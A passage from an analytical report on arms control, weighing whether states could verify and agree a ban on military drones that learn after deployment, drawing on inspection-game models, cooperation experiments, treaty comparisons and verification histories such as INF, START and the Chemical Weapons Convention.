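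Cheating is also easier to deter if the state can't tell when a check has taken place. Avenhaus considers a year with one check before a final inspection that is certain to find any violation. If the state notices the check, it knows it is safe until the end of the year. Ignoring false alarms and missed violations, the penalty must then be at least half the value of a full year of undetected cheating to deter it. If the state doesn't notice the check, about 37% is enough. On-site inspectors are hard to miss, so this advantage would apply mainly to remote monitoring. The calculation also assumes that a violation in March is still visible in December, which is true of a ship but may not be true of a parameter file that has since been overwritten.

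### Months of warning, or none

Inspectors have more chances to detect a violation that takes a long time. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses "critical time" for the period within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to serve its purpose. In the notation introduced earlier, this is *B* − *R*, the breakout time minus the time other states need to respond.

Large warships between the world wars had a long breakout time. They took years to complete and usually stood in open dockyards, so, as Coe and Vaynman recount, governments could rely on spies and newspapers. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" to verify the number of ships and the size of their guns. If a battleship takes three years to build and a rival has only an 8% chance of noticing it in any month, the rival has a 95% chance of noticing it before completion. At the same monthly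 rate, the rival has only an 8% chance of noticing a software violation that takes one month before it is complete.

Missiles fall in between. A state that has destroyed its missiles needs factories, launchers and crews to rebuild its stock, and that takes far longer than sending out a file. But the intermediate-range missiles of the 1980s were small, and their mobile launchers could move at night and escape satellites, so the two sides needed inspectors on the ground.

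A state that had been complying would give more warning if it began to cheat, because collecting data, training a model and testing it on real aircraft could take weeks or months. But much of this work happens on ordinary computers and resembles permitted research. To get the extra warning, the inspector would have to look inside laboratories, where a state keeps some of the secrets it least wants a rival to see.

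### Why better inspection can prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman regard this transparency-security trade-off as the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, state A monitors and state B may arm. In each short period, B can pay *k* for a chance λ of acquiring a weapon that would improve its position by *G*. A deal saves the two sides *S* in total compared with an arms race or a war. A can offer B up to all of that saving as a reward for complying, and withdraws it if monitoring reveals an attempt to arm or if the finished weapon appears. Let τ be the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt. If the next period counts almost as much as the present one, B can be held to the deal when

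(λ + τ(1 − λ))*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain. With invented values of 10 for *S*, 40 for *G* and 1 for *k*, a slow weapon with a 5% chance of success per period requires a τ of only about 5%. The required τ rises to 22% if the chance of success is 10%, and to 63% if it is 20%, so a rival has to watch a state more closely when that state can arm faster.

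But A also learns about B's other weaknesses from close monitoring. Beyond some level of openness, A would gain more by using that knowledge to attack or build countermeasures than by keeping the deal. B foresees this and won't open up that far, so an agreement is possible only if the monitoring A needs stays below that level. With learning drones, letting A examine the model file may already exceed it.

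In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, however tempting it was to cheat and however slowly A could respond. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of B's arming as soon as it began and would be no worse off than without a deal, and both would save money until then. For software, perfect monitoring would have to be continuous, because a violation can begin and end between two visits.

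Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq's weapons programmes after 1990, the negotiations between the world wars, and the Cold War. The contrast is clearest between the wars, when the naval powers limited large warships without inspections because they could watch one another's dockyards from outside. They failed to limit air and land forces, since a factory making civil aircraft could switch to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as Allied supervision of Germany had shown, but Britain didn't want them at home. Its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that if inspections revealed this, France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

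Iraq also fits the theory. It had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, because Saddam Hussein feared that visits to his palaces would help the United States overthrow him.

According to Coe and Vaynman, these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but they cover only three settings, which Coe and Vaynman chose themselves. They also judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said at the time, and an official who dislikes inspection for other reasons can always cite secrecy. In their Cold War evidence, for example, Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their generals resisted inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength, and a treaty followed. Some of today's objections to opening up military software may also be pretexts, but a rival can't easily tell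 which.

A neutral inspector who reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" would in principle remove the trade-off. But each side would have to trust the inspector to report honestly and to keep out the other side's spies, and in Iraq the CIA reportedly placed its own people on the inspection teams.

### Where on-board learning falls

Political scientists have extended this reasoning to dual-use technologies, which have both military and civilian uses. Inspectors need to see more when a weapon is hard to distinguish from civilian technology. Inspections reveal more damaging information when armies and industries also use the technology for many other purposes. A comparison of 24 weapon technologies fits this account fairly well.

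| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell from civilian versions | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements monitored from outside or through restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell from civilian versions | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspections that states accept | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites: almost no agreements |

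The two problems combine in the case of satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. In the talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, the Soviet Union wanted the US Space Shuttle listed as a weapon. Inspections might have settled such disputes, but the United States feared what they would reveal about its other spacecraft.

On-board learning seems to do badly on both measures. A drone that learns may look exactly like one that doesn't, and the code that updates its parameters may be the same code a delivery company or rescue service uses. A state also doesn't need to convert a factory to turn the permitted version into the forbidden one. As for integration, an army that uses learning software to recognise tanks will probably want it for navigation, maintenance and intelligence too, so an inspector who understands one system learns something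 about the others.

But a technology can move between these groups. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and nuclear missiles, and American analysts struggled to tell the two apart. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Armies could try something similar by putting a weapon's target recognition on a separate chip that can't write to its own memory. Inspectors could then examine that chip without seeing the rest of the weapon, but the weapon would be less flexible.

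States could also ban learning in all drones, including civilian ones, so that any learning software in a drone would be a violation. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles by the same logic, but would have lost the vehicles' value to the civilian economy.

The other option is to limit what weapons do rather than their software. A rule against striking anything outside an approved list of targets can be enforced without inspecting the model, but evidence of a violation is available only after the strike. The comparison of technologies is also fairly rough, since it rates each one only as high or low. Only five of the 24 technologies are both hard to distinguish and widely used, and states may have left some of those five unlimited because they valued them too much.

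### What people do when the evidence is noisy

Inspections will sometimes be wrong even under a good treaty, and a government that retaliates at every alarm could destroy a limit that both sides want. Economists have studied this problem in experiments where people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game that models the even race, for small sums of money. Some of the players' moves, or what they see of each other's moves, are changed at random.

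For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber recruited 384 volunteers through a laboratory at Harvard. The volunteers played a repeated game in pairs, with a one-in-eight chance after each round that the game would end and they would get new partners. In the version most favourable to cooperation, a player could pay 2 points to give the other 8. The computer sometimes reversed a player's choice, and the partner saw only the reversed move, without knowing whether it was deliberate.

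| Chance that a move is reversed | Moves that were cooperative | Players who kept cooperating after a partner's first defection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% |

The small error rate did not measurably reduce cooperation, while the larger one reduced it by 19 percentage points. Players seem to have coped by becoming more lenient, often waiting for a second or third defection before punishing. Cooperation also depended heavily on how much it benefited the partner. At the higher error rate, it fell to 32% when giving up 2 points gave the partner only 3, a version of the game in which constant defection is the only equilibrium. A catalogue of repeated experiments, FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, lists one replication of the study, from 2016, as successful.

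In that experiment both players saw the same record of moves. Rival intelligence services usually see different evidence, and neither knows exactly what the other has seen. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, tested this difference with 206 people at New York University. In one group, players saw each other's moves exactly. In a second, both players saw the same signals, each wrong 10% of the time. In a third, each player saw only a private signal about the other's move, with the same error rate. The average payoffs were the same in all three groups.

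Once the players had some experience, they cooperated 46% of the time with exact information, 58% with shared noisy signals and 46% with private ones. Noise didn't reduce cooperation, although theory suggests that cooperation should be much harder to sustain with private signals. Aoyagi and colleagues (2019) also found cooperation under all three conditions, and more lenient play when the signals were noisy.

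Other experiments are less encouraging. Aoyagi and colleagues cite one from 2009 in which cooperation fell steadily as noise increased. *Private Monitoring Revisited* finds that people cooperate less with private signals than with shared ones only when cooperating means giving up a lot relative to the benefit. A state that expects to win the race could well be in that position.

Leniency also weakens deterrence in the inspection game. Suppose other states overlook half of the violations they detect. A state caught cheating then has an even chance of keeping its gain of 2 or losing 6, so it loses 2 on average, and the probability of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 25% to 50%. The players in these experiments had some reason to be patient, because a single bad move could be an accident. A state has less reason to overlook the first sign of learning drones, because its rival may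 have planned the violation to look like an accident.

These experiments are weak evidence about how states behave, partly because the stakes were small. In the Harvard game, a player who cooperated with a defector got 8 points less than from mutual cooperation, or about 27 cents, and players took 1.3 seconds on average to decide. They knew the payoffs and the exact error rate, and a computer produced the errors at random, whereas a state studies the inspector's methods and then chooses what to hide. No player gained a lasting advantage from one defection, but an army might gain one from a season of combat data. On the other hand, the players couldn't talk to each other, while governments can ask for an explanation before they retaliate.

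## Comparisons of past weapons treaties: which limits states accepted

The models and laboratory games relied on invented payoffs. Past treaties show which limits governments accepted when the stakes were real, and several researchers have compared them to find out why some limits lasted and others didn't. Nearly all of these limits concern objects such as mines, shells and ships, so applying the lessons to software takes some care.

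### Forty-four attempts at restraint

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared 44 attempts at arms control for CNAS, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives). They count an attempt as a success if it restrained what states built, deployed or used. They judged that 29 attempts succeeded at least in part, six failed, three were short-lived and three collapsed after the Cold War. For the other three, all ancient, no record shows whether armies obeyed.

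Scharre and Lamberth explain the results by how much states want a limit and how workable it is. States want a limit when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising relative to its military value. A limit is workable when the rule is clear, armies can follow it in combat, rivals can see violations, and few states have to take part. Earlier successes also help. For example, the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines probably made the cluster munitions treaty possible.

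Rules that allow a weapon but restrict its use in war have done badly. Of the three in the table, those on submarines and landmines failed, and those on incendiary weapons had mixed results. States agreed in the 1930s that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine that surfaces to do this gives up its main protection, and compliance collapsed in the Second World War. CNAS suggests that a complete ban might have held, but states considered banning submarines in 1899 and 1921–22 and never ratified a ban.

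*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a comment in the Yale Law Journal, draws the opposite lesson from the landmine rules as revised in 1996, arguing that the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban. Both arguments may be partly right, because a state can find a rule on use easier to sign than a ban but harder to keep. An agreement to switch off a drone's learning in battle would be such a rule.

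CNAS also finds that an agreement's legal status has had little or no bearing on its success, which weakens the case for making a binding treaty the main goal. All three attempts in the table with no explicit agreement succeeded. In one, Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet during the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with it. But historians mostly notice unwritten restraint when it works, because a failed attempt leaves no document.

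Scharre and Lamberth think a general ban on AI would be as hopeless as a ban on industrialisation in the 1890s. But states did limit particular products of industry, so they might also limit particular uses of AI. For technologies that are still changing, Scharre and Lamberth recommend rules about a weapon's purpose rather than its technical details. In 1899, delegates banned gas-filled projectiles but not gas released from canisters, and Germany used that gap in the First World War. A ban on changing a drone's parameters in flight could leave a similar gap, because engineers could have the drone adapt by storing notes in memory instead.

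### What kinds of weapon states give up

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, reviews the legal rules on 13 kinds of weapon and identifies six properties that affect whether states accept a limit. States resist limits on effective weapons, especially those that can reach previously safe enemies or win a war outright. They also resist limits on widely deployed weapons, because armies already depend on them, and on disruptive weapons, which can upset the military or social order. The medieval Church, for example, failed to ban the crossbow, which let a commoner kill a knight.

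States have been readier to ban weapons that lack medical compatibility, meaning that field hospitals can't treat the wounds with their usual methods, as when a weapon leaves fragments X-rays can't detect. Notoriety, or public disapproval, also makes a limit more likely. Novelty has had mixed effects, as states accepted early rules on chemical and biological weapons but resisted early rules on submarines.

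The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons shows how a limit can fail once the weapon becomes more effective. States renewed the five-year ban in 1907, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia, all parties to the first version, didn't ratify the second. By then the aeroplane had arrived, and it was much more useful than a balloon because a pilot could steer it to a target. The 1907 version is technically still in force, but it did almost nothing to restrain bombing in later wars.

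Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, suggests that more states might have ratified the 1907 version if it hadn't also covered "other new methods of a similar nature", a phrase meant to anticipate new technology. The ban on gas was worded narrowly enough for Germany to find a way round it. Anyone drafting a rule on learning software must also choose between broad wording that states may reject and narrow wording that they can evade.

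Crootof derives eight traits of successful bans from a history that includes crossbows, submarines and nuclear weapons. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon isn't very effective, armies have another way to do the same job, and the rule is clear and narrow. An earlier rule to build on, public campaigning, and commitment from the states that matter also help. The other two traits are that the weapon causes needless suffering or can't be aimed at soldiers alone. She thinks these do little by themselves, because campaigners make such claims about most weapons and states dispute them. Most failed bans covered weapons that were both very effective and the only way to do a particular job.

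Conditions strongly favoured the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers to aim and to dazzle. No state had used a blinding laser in combat. The US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development, but Watts says armies seem to have wanted such systems mainly to disable optical sensors. Crootof (2015) reports in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no party had broken the ban.

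Human Rights Watch offered the ban on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons before armies field them. Crootof disagrees. She combines her list of traits with Watts's to get 12 conditions, and finds that only one, public campaigning, favours a ban on autonomous weapons. Armies already use some of these weapons, which can react faster than any person, and outsiders can't easily tell how autonomous a system is. For example, observers have given conflicting accounts of how autonomous one South Korean sentry gun is.

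Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, also expects states to resist, largely because nobody is sure how effective the weapons will be. That uncertainty gives a government a reason to wait. It differs from the uncertainty in the models, which was about which state would win the race and made an early agreement easier.

The landmine ban shows that states can give up even a widely used weapon. The 1980 rules on where armies could lay mines failed, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. When CCW members discussed the problem in 1995, only 14 supported a ban. Campaign groups and sympathetic governments then moved the talks outside the CCW and its consensus rule, and 122 states signed a ban in 1997.

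States negotiated the cluster munitions treaty outside the CCW too. According to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), they agreed on the goal in advance, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. By 2022, 164 states had joined the mine treaty and 123 the cluster treaty, but the United States, Russia and China had joined neither. Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions against each other.

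The wording of the cluster treaty matters for software because it makes a weapon's ability to find its own target part of what makes it legal. The treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and can destroy or deactivate itself. Australia wanted to keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions, and made sure the definition allowed it.

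### How much checking states accepted

Wan and colleagues also sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels, based on how much oversight states wrote into them, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, they can only raise concerns with one another, and at the lowest there is no oversight.

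The largest group of agreements, about 50 or nearly 40% of the total, has no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START. A limit on adaptive software that needs independent inspectors would therefore require something states have rarely agreed to in the past 25 years.

The figures are weaker evidence of whether oversight makes a limit work, because Wan and colleagues coded what the agreements provide for, not whether states complied. They also did the analysis during a two-day research event. The blinding-laser ban has no inspectors and has one of the best records of any weapons treaty. A software treaty without inspectors would have to rely on outside observation, as the interwar naval limits did, but outsiders would see very little.

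Wan and colleagues conclude that strong verification depends on mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. They may be right, but a count by decade can't separate the effect of trust from the effects of everything else that changed when the Cold War ended.

### Whether compliance means that a treaty worked

A good compliance record can be misleading, because states may choose treaties that they can keep without effort. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) make this argument in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, a reply to scholars who had found that states usually keep their agreements without much threat of punishment. They compare those scholars to a school official who finds that an orchestra makes no more mistakes than before its rehearsals were cut, and decides that rehearsals are useless without noticing that the orchestra has switched to easier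 music.

Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently than they would have without it. In their model, two states start with tariffs of 100% and can retaliate if the other breaks an agreement to lower them. If each period counts for 95% as much as the one before, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating.

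One study found that many American arms agreements since 1945 required little. The SALT II nuclear treaty, for example, would have let the number of weapons grow by 50–70%. A few treaties from around the end of the Cold War did require large cuts, but the study questions how much they prove, because the Soviet system that might have gone on arming had disappeared. It also notes that states violated the ambitious naval treaty of the 1920s more than any other arms agreement.

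Their argument casts doubt on the comparison's strongest example of success, the ban on blinding people with lasers. If armies wanted lasers for use against sensors, they gave up almost nothing by accepting the ban, and their compliance is weak evidence that a treaty can restrain them. States would also comply with a ban on on-board learning in the Harpy, because the Harpy never learns.

The usual reply is that a treaty can attract states that would have complied anyway and still change what they do. The most developed debate on this concerns a promise by members of the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, argues that researchers must account for the conditions that led states to sign before crediting the promise with any effect. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International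 Treaties*, accept that selection is a problem but dispute her statistical method and maintain that treaties can both select and constrain. Their argument shows that this is possible, but a promise about payments is weak evidence about weapons treaties.

The closest statistical evidence on weapons concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). According to the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, a book by Kaplow uses several quantitative tests to show that the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. But CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies with varying results, and discusses whether statistics can determine the treaty's effect.

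Landmines may offer better evidence, because the treaty made states destroy weapons they owned. CNAS reports that states have removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines since they signed it, but suggests that many felt they were giving up something they no longer used, which is what Downs and colleagues would expect. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack and thought they might need mines. A state has little reason to leave a treaty that doesn't constrain it, so the ban must have been constraining these five by then.

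### Scoring software that adapts

Watts and Crootof wrote their criteria for whole weapons. The table below applies them, together with Scharre and Lamberth's practical conditions, to a ban on one feature of weapons, on-board learning. The scores are judgements, and many are open to dispute.

| Criterion | Effect on a ban | Why someone might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Military effectiveness | Hurts | Learning can overwrite old knowledge, and its value in combat is unproven |
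| Another way to do the job | Helps | Updates are a substitute only if they reach the drone in time |
| Wide deployment | Helps for now | An army could field learning drones without telling anyone |
| Novelty | Unclear | It has worked both ways for earlier weapons |
| Disruptiveness | Hurts | Learning may turn out to change little in war |
| Medical compatibility and needless suffering | Hurts slightly | The wounds are the same as from other weapons, so there is little to dispute |
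| Indiscriminate effects | Unclear | A drone may learn to hit the wrong things, but tight mission parameters could limit the harm |
| Notoriety | Helps | Campaigners object to machines that choose whom to kill, whether or not they learn |
| Clear and narrow rule | Unclear | A ban on parameter changes is clear but leaves out memory |
| Earlier rules to build on | Hurts | The duty to review new weapons legally might count as a start |
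| Commitment by important states | Hurts | A group of other states could go first, as with landmines |
| Ability to comply in combat | Hurts | A chip that can't write to its own memory would remove the temptation |
| Visible violations | Hurts | Better technical tests could change this |
| Few states needed | Hurts | Only a few armies may be able to train a learning drone that works well |

Counting the rows would be misleading because effectiveness, disruptiveness and the lack of a substitute overlap a good deal, and Crootof deliberately leaves open how much weight each of her traits deserves. Scharre and Lamberth read both lawyers as treating effectiveness as probably the most important trait, and it is one of those that count against arms control here.

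States would be less likely to accept a ban on updates than a ban on on-board learning. Armies already update fielded systems and have no obvious substitute for doing so, and few governments would give up the ability to fix a fault.

Whether states would accept a ban on on-board learning depends mostly on whether updates are a good enough substitute. If engineers can retrain a model on pictures of tyre-covered tanks and send it out overnight, an army gives up little by banning learning in flight, just as it did by accepting dazzling lasers in place of blinding ones. But an underwater drone may be out of contact for weeks, and an enemy can jam the radio link to an aircraft. For such systems, the ban would be more like the submarine ban that states refused to ratify.

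The better updates substitute for on-board learning, the more willing states will be to ban it, and the less the ban will change. This is the kind of problem Downs and colleagues described. The ban could still be worth having for the records and tests that come with updates, but it wouldn't do much to slow a race between states to adapt their systems.

### How far the comparisons reach

Crootof's 12 conditions can combine in 4,096 ways even if each is only present or absent, but Scharre and Lamberth have only 44 cases. The cases aren't independent either, since many of the same groups campaigned against both landmines and cluster munitions. The researchers also derived their factors from the history the factors are supposed to explain, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be.

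The comparisons also have a selection problem, because they cover weapons that somebody tried to limit and omit the many that nobody did. Success is partly a matter of opinion, too. Scharre and Lamberth rate the landmine treaty as generally successful in their table but call its effect on restraint mixed in their text. Watts concedes that politics, timing and even personalities may matter more than the weapon's characteristics.

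Sauer explains in *Stepping back from the brink* that people generally expect new law on autonomous weapons to require states to keep human control over the use of force, not to prohibit a category of weapon. Such a law could, for example, require a person to approve every change to a drone's software. Most of the treaties compared here prohibit states from owning or using certain weapons, so they offer little guidance on whether states would comply with such a requirement.

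None of the 44 cases involved a banned feature that a state could switch on by loading a file. The closest precedents are probably the rules on how weapons may be used. A submarine captain needed only a new order to start sinking ships without warning, and the rule against it collapsed. But the survivors and their government knew at once what had happened, whereas a crew whose tank is hit by a drone can't tell whether the drone learned to recognise the tank during the flight or received an update that morning.

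## Case histories of verification: how compliance was checked and evaded

Inspectors have sometimes managed to tell apart weapons that look alike. Their methods, and the ways states evaded them, are a better guide than treaty texts alone to what an inspector could do about a drone that adapts after deployment. Large ships were the easiest weapons to check, and biological weapons were the hardest.

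### Warships that anyone could count

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. It limited each battleship to 35,000 tons and each cruiser to 10,000. Even without inspectors, the parties could count one another's hulls and estimate a ship's length from photographs. Weight was harder to judge, since it depends on armour and machinery that an observer can't see. Each navy calculated the weight of its own ships, ready for sea but without fuel, and reported it to the others.

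Some navies understated their ships' tonnage. Italy's Zara-class cruisers each weighed more than 11,000 tons, above the treaty limit of 10,000. Britain got a chance to measure one of them, the *Gorizia*, in 1936 only because an explosion had sent it into dock at Gibraltar. An excess of 10 or 15% made a cruiser tougher but barely changed the balance between fleets, so outside observation was probably good enough to protect the limits that mattered most.

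Japan's Mogami-class cruisers are a more worrying precedent for software. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, set a separate limit on cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches, and Japan had used up its share. It gave the new ships fifteen 6.1-inch guns, on mountings designed to take 8-inch guns later. At the end of 1934, having failed to win equality with Britain and the United States, Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed two years later. By 1940 the cruisers had their 8-inch guns. An observer who measured the guns in 1935 would have found that they complied. A drone could similarly carry learning code that is switched off, and switching it on might take seconds rather than the months in a shipyard needed to change a cruiser's guns.

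Once free of the treaty, Japan also built two battleships that weighed nearly twice the old limit. It hid them behind screens, and American intelligence underestimated the size of their guns for most of the war. Watching dockyards from outside had worked partly because the builders weren't trying very hard to hide their ships.

### Telling two missiles apart

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it was the first arms control treaty between the two countries with intrusive verification. By the end of May 1991, the two countries had destroyed all of the nearly 2,700 missiles they had declared.

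The treaty still allowed the Soviet Union to build the SS-25, a long-range missile made at the same factory, at Votkinsk in the Urals, as the banned SS-20. Fujimoto and Benz call the two missiles externally identical. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the US inspection agency's official history, more precisely describes their first stages, canisters and railway wagons as similar. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long respectively. To be sure that no SS-20 was leaving in an SS-25 canister, American inspectors had to detect this 20-centimetre difference in second-stage length inside a closed container.

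Up to 30 inspectors lived beside the factory and watched its gates day and night, under an arrangement that could last up to 13 years. They had no right to go inside. They could weigh and measure any wagon big enough to hold a banned missile, and scan it with an imaging machine that showed the length and diameter of the missile in its canister. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile at random and have its canister opened. If one canister in 20 had held an SS-20, eight openings would have had about a 34% chance of finding at least one. That is above the 25% that deterred cheating in the earlier inspection game, and the scanner made cheating even riskier.

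Soviet officials objected to the scanner, and the inspectors could start using it only after the two sides agreed on changes to the machine and its operation. According to the Federation of American Scientists page on the episode, the scanner could still do what the treaty required after these changes. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, which the United States offered for reciprocity.

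Inspectors needed a different method at missile bases because the Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases to hold SS-25s. An SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and an SS-25 carried one. Plutonium gives off neutrons that pass through a canister wall, so three warheads produce a different neutron pattern outside the canister than one does. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the two sides used this difference to check the canisters. In the summer of 1989, an American team measured known missiles of both types, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark. On later inspections, a canister passed if its reading was within 50% of the benchmark. Otherwise, the Soviets had to open it. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random and look inside, regardless of the readings.

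The inspectors learned roughly how many warheads were in a canister but little about their design. That is about as close as any real inspection has come to revealing only whether a state was complying, which Coe and Vaynman's model requires. Sandia Lab News reports that later treaties used the same equipment to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

An equivalent test for learning drones would need one reference drone that learns, one that doesn't, and a measurement that reliably differs between them. The neutron test had an advantage because plutonium emits neutrons whether or not its owner wants it to, whereas a programmer has far more freedom to choose what a drone's software shows an inspector.

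The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of having secretly developed and flight-tested a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile's range was below 500 kilometres. An inspector can measure the length of a missile's second stage while the missile is stationary, but not the missile's range. In 2018 US intelligence described tests that each looked lawful on their own. It said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed test launcher, which the treaty permitted for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and had then flown it less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher.

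Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, tentatively concludes from this episode that American monitoring was adequate, since it found the missile. Detection was quick enough, but the response didn't bring Russia back into compliance. *The Moratorium That Was None*, an analyst's post that argues the missile clearly exceeds the limit, counts more than 30 approaches to Russia before the United States decided to withdraw. In December 2017 the United States restricted exports to two Russian firms that had worked on the missile, but Russia kept it. The American withdrawal in 2019 then ended the limit for both sides. NIPP (2026) blames the Russian violation for the end of the treaty, while Russia Matters notes that Russia had complaints of its own about American conduct.

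### Missiles that kept improving

Long-range missiles are a closer parallel to AI that adapts, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept improving them while treaties were in force. The first limits, set in 1972, relied on satellites alone for verification because the Soviet Union regarded inspections as a cover for spying. Satellites can count silos, but they can't see how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut these forces, therefore counted every missile as carrying the number of warheads agreed for its type, however many it actually carried.

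START I counted a modified missile as a new type if, for example, its launch weight or length changed by 10% or the diameter of its first stage by 5%. Percentages like these are a workable way to define a material modification of hardware, but they would not work for a neural network. Changing a few parameters can alter what a drone treats as a tank, while retraining can shift every parameter a little and leave the drone's decisions almost the same.

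START I also made the two sides share the measurements that a missile radios back during a test flight, which helped each side work out how many warheads the other's new missiles could release. Either side could encrypt or withhold this data on only 11 flights a year. The successor treaty, New START, kept some of this sharing, though its chief American negotiator thought it was no longer necessary. According to Baker, she believed it was included because certain senators valued it. Rivals could also exchange test results on drones, but a drone with on-board learning changes from the version its owners tested, whereas a missile stays much the same.

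New START took effect in 2011 and replaced the agreed numbers with actual counts. Inspectors watched the other side open the front of a missile, then counted the warheads under a soft cover that hid their shape. Each side could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, including those not in use, according to NTI's *The End of New START*. Each also had to show the other any new types of weapon.

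These arrangements depended on goodwill that a war could remove. START I let either party suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its forces in a crisis. Armies would probably want a similar clause for drones, although a crisis is when they would be most eager to load new software. Under New START, inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. The State Department then reported three years running that it couldn't confirm Russian compliance with the warhead limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the department judged from remote monitoring that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024.

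New START expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing has replaced it. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts that Russia had offered to respect the central limits for another year, without verification, but President Trump turned this down. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps towards limits. In December no negotiations were under way.

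The Federation's estimates of how fast the United States could now add warheads show that breakout time depends on what a state already has in place. Crews could load bombers within days or weeks, because hundreds of weapons are stored at the same bases. Adding warheads to submarines would take many months, because each boat must return to port, and refilling 50 empty silos would probably take several years. A fleet of drones that lacks only a forbidden file is most like the bombers, because the rest of the system is already in place.

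### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers a technology that civilian industry also uses. Its 193 parties must declare their stockpiles, and their chemical companies must report work with listed chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit both the stockpiles and the companies. They monitored the destruction of all declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes, which ended in 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its own.

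The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for permitted uses and holds types and amounts that fit those uses. Chlorine is legal for treating water but not for dropping on a town from a helicopter. This broad definition has helped the ban cover new chemicals. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later a nerve agent of the Novichok family, which Russia had never declared, poisoned a former Russian spy in England. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it. Routine inspections didn't cover the agent because it wasn't on the convention's lists, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. The parties added the family to the lists in 2019.

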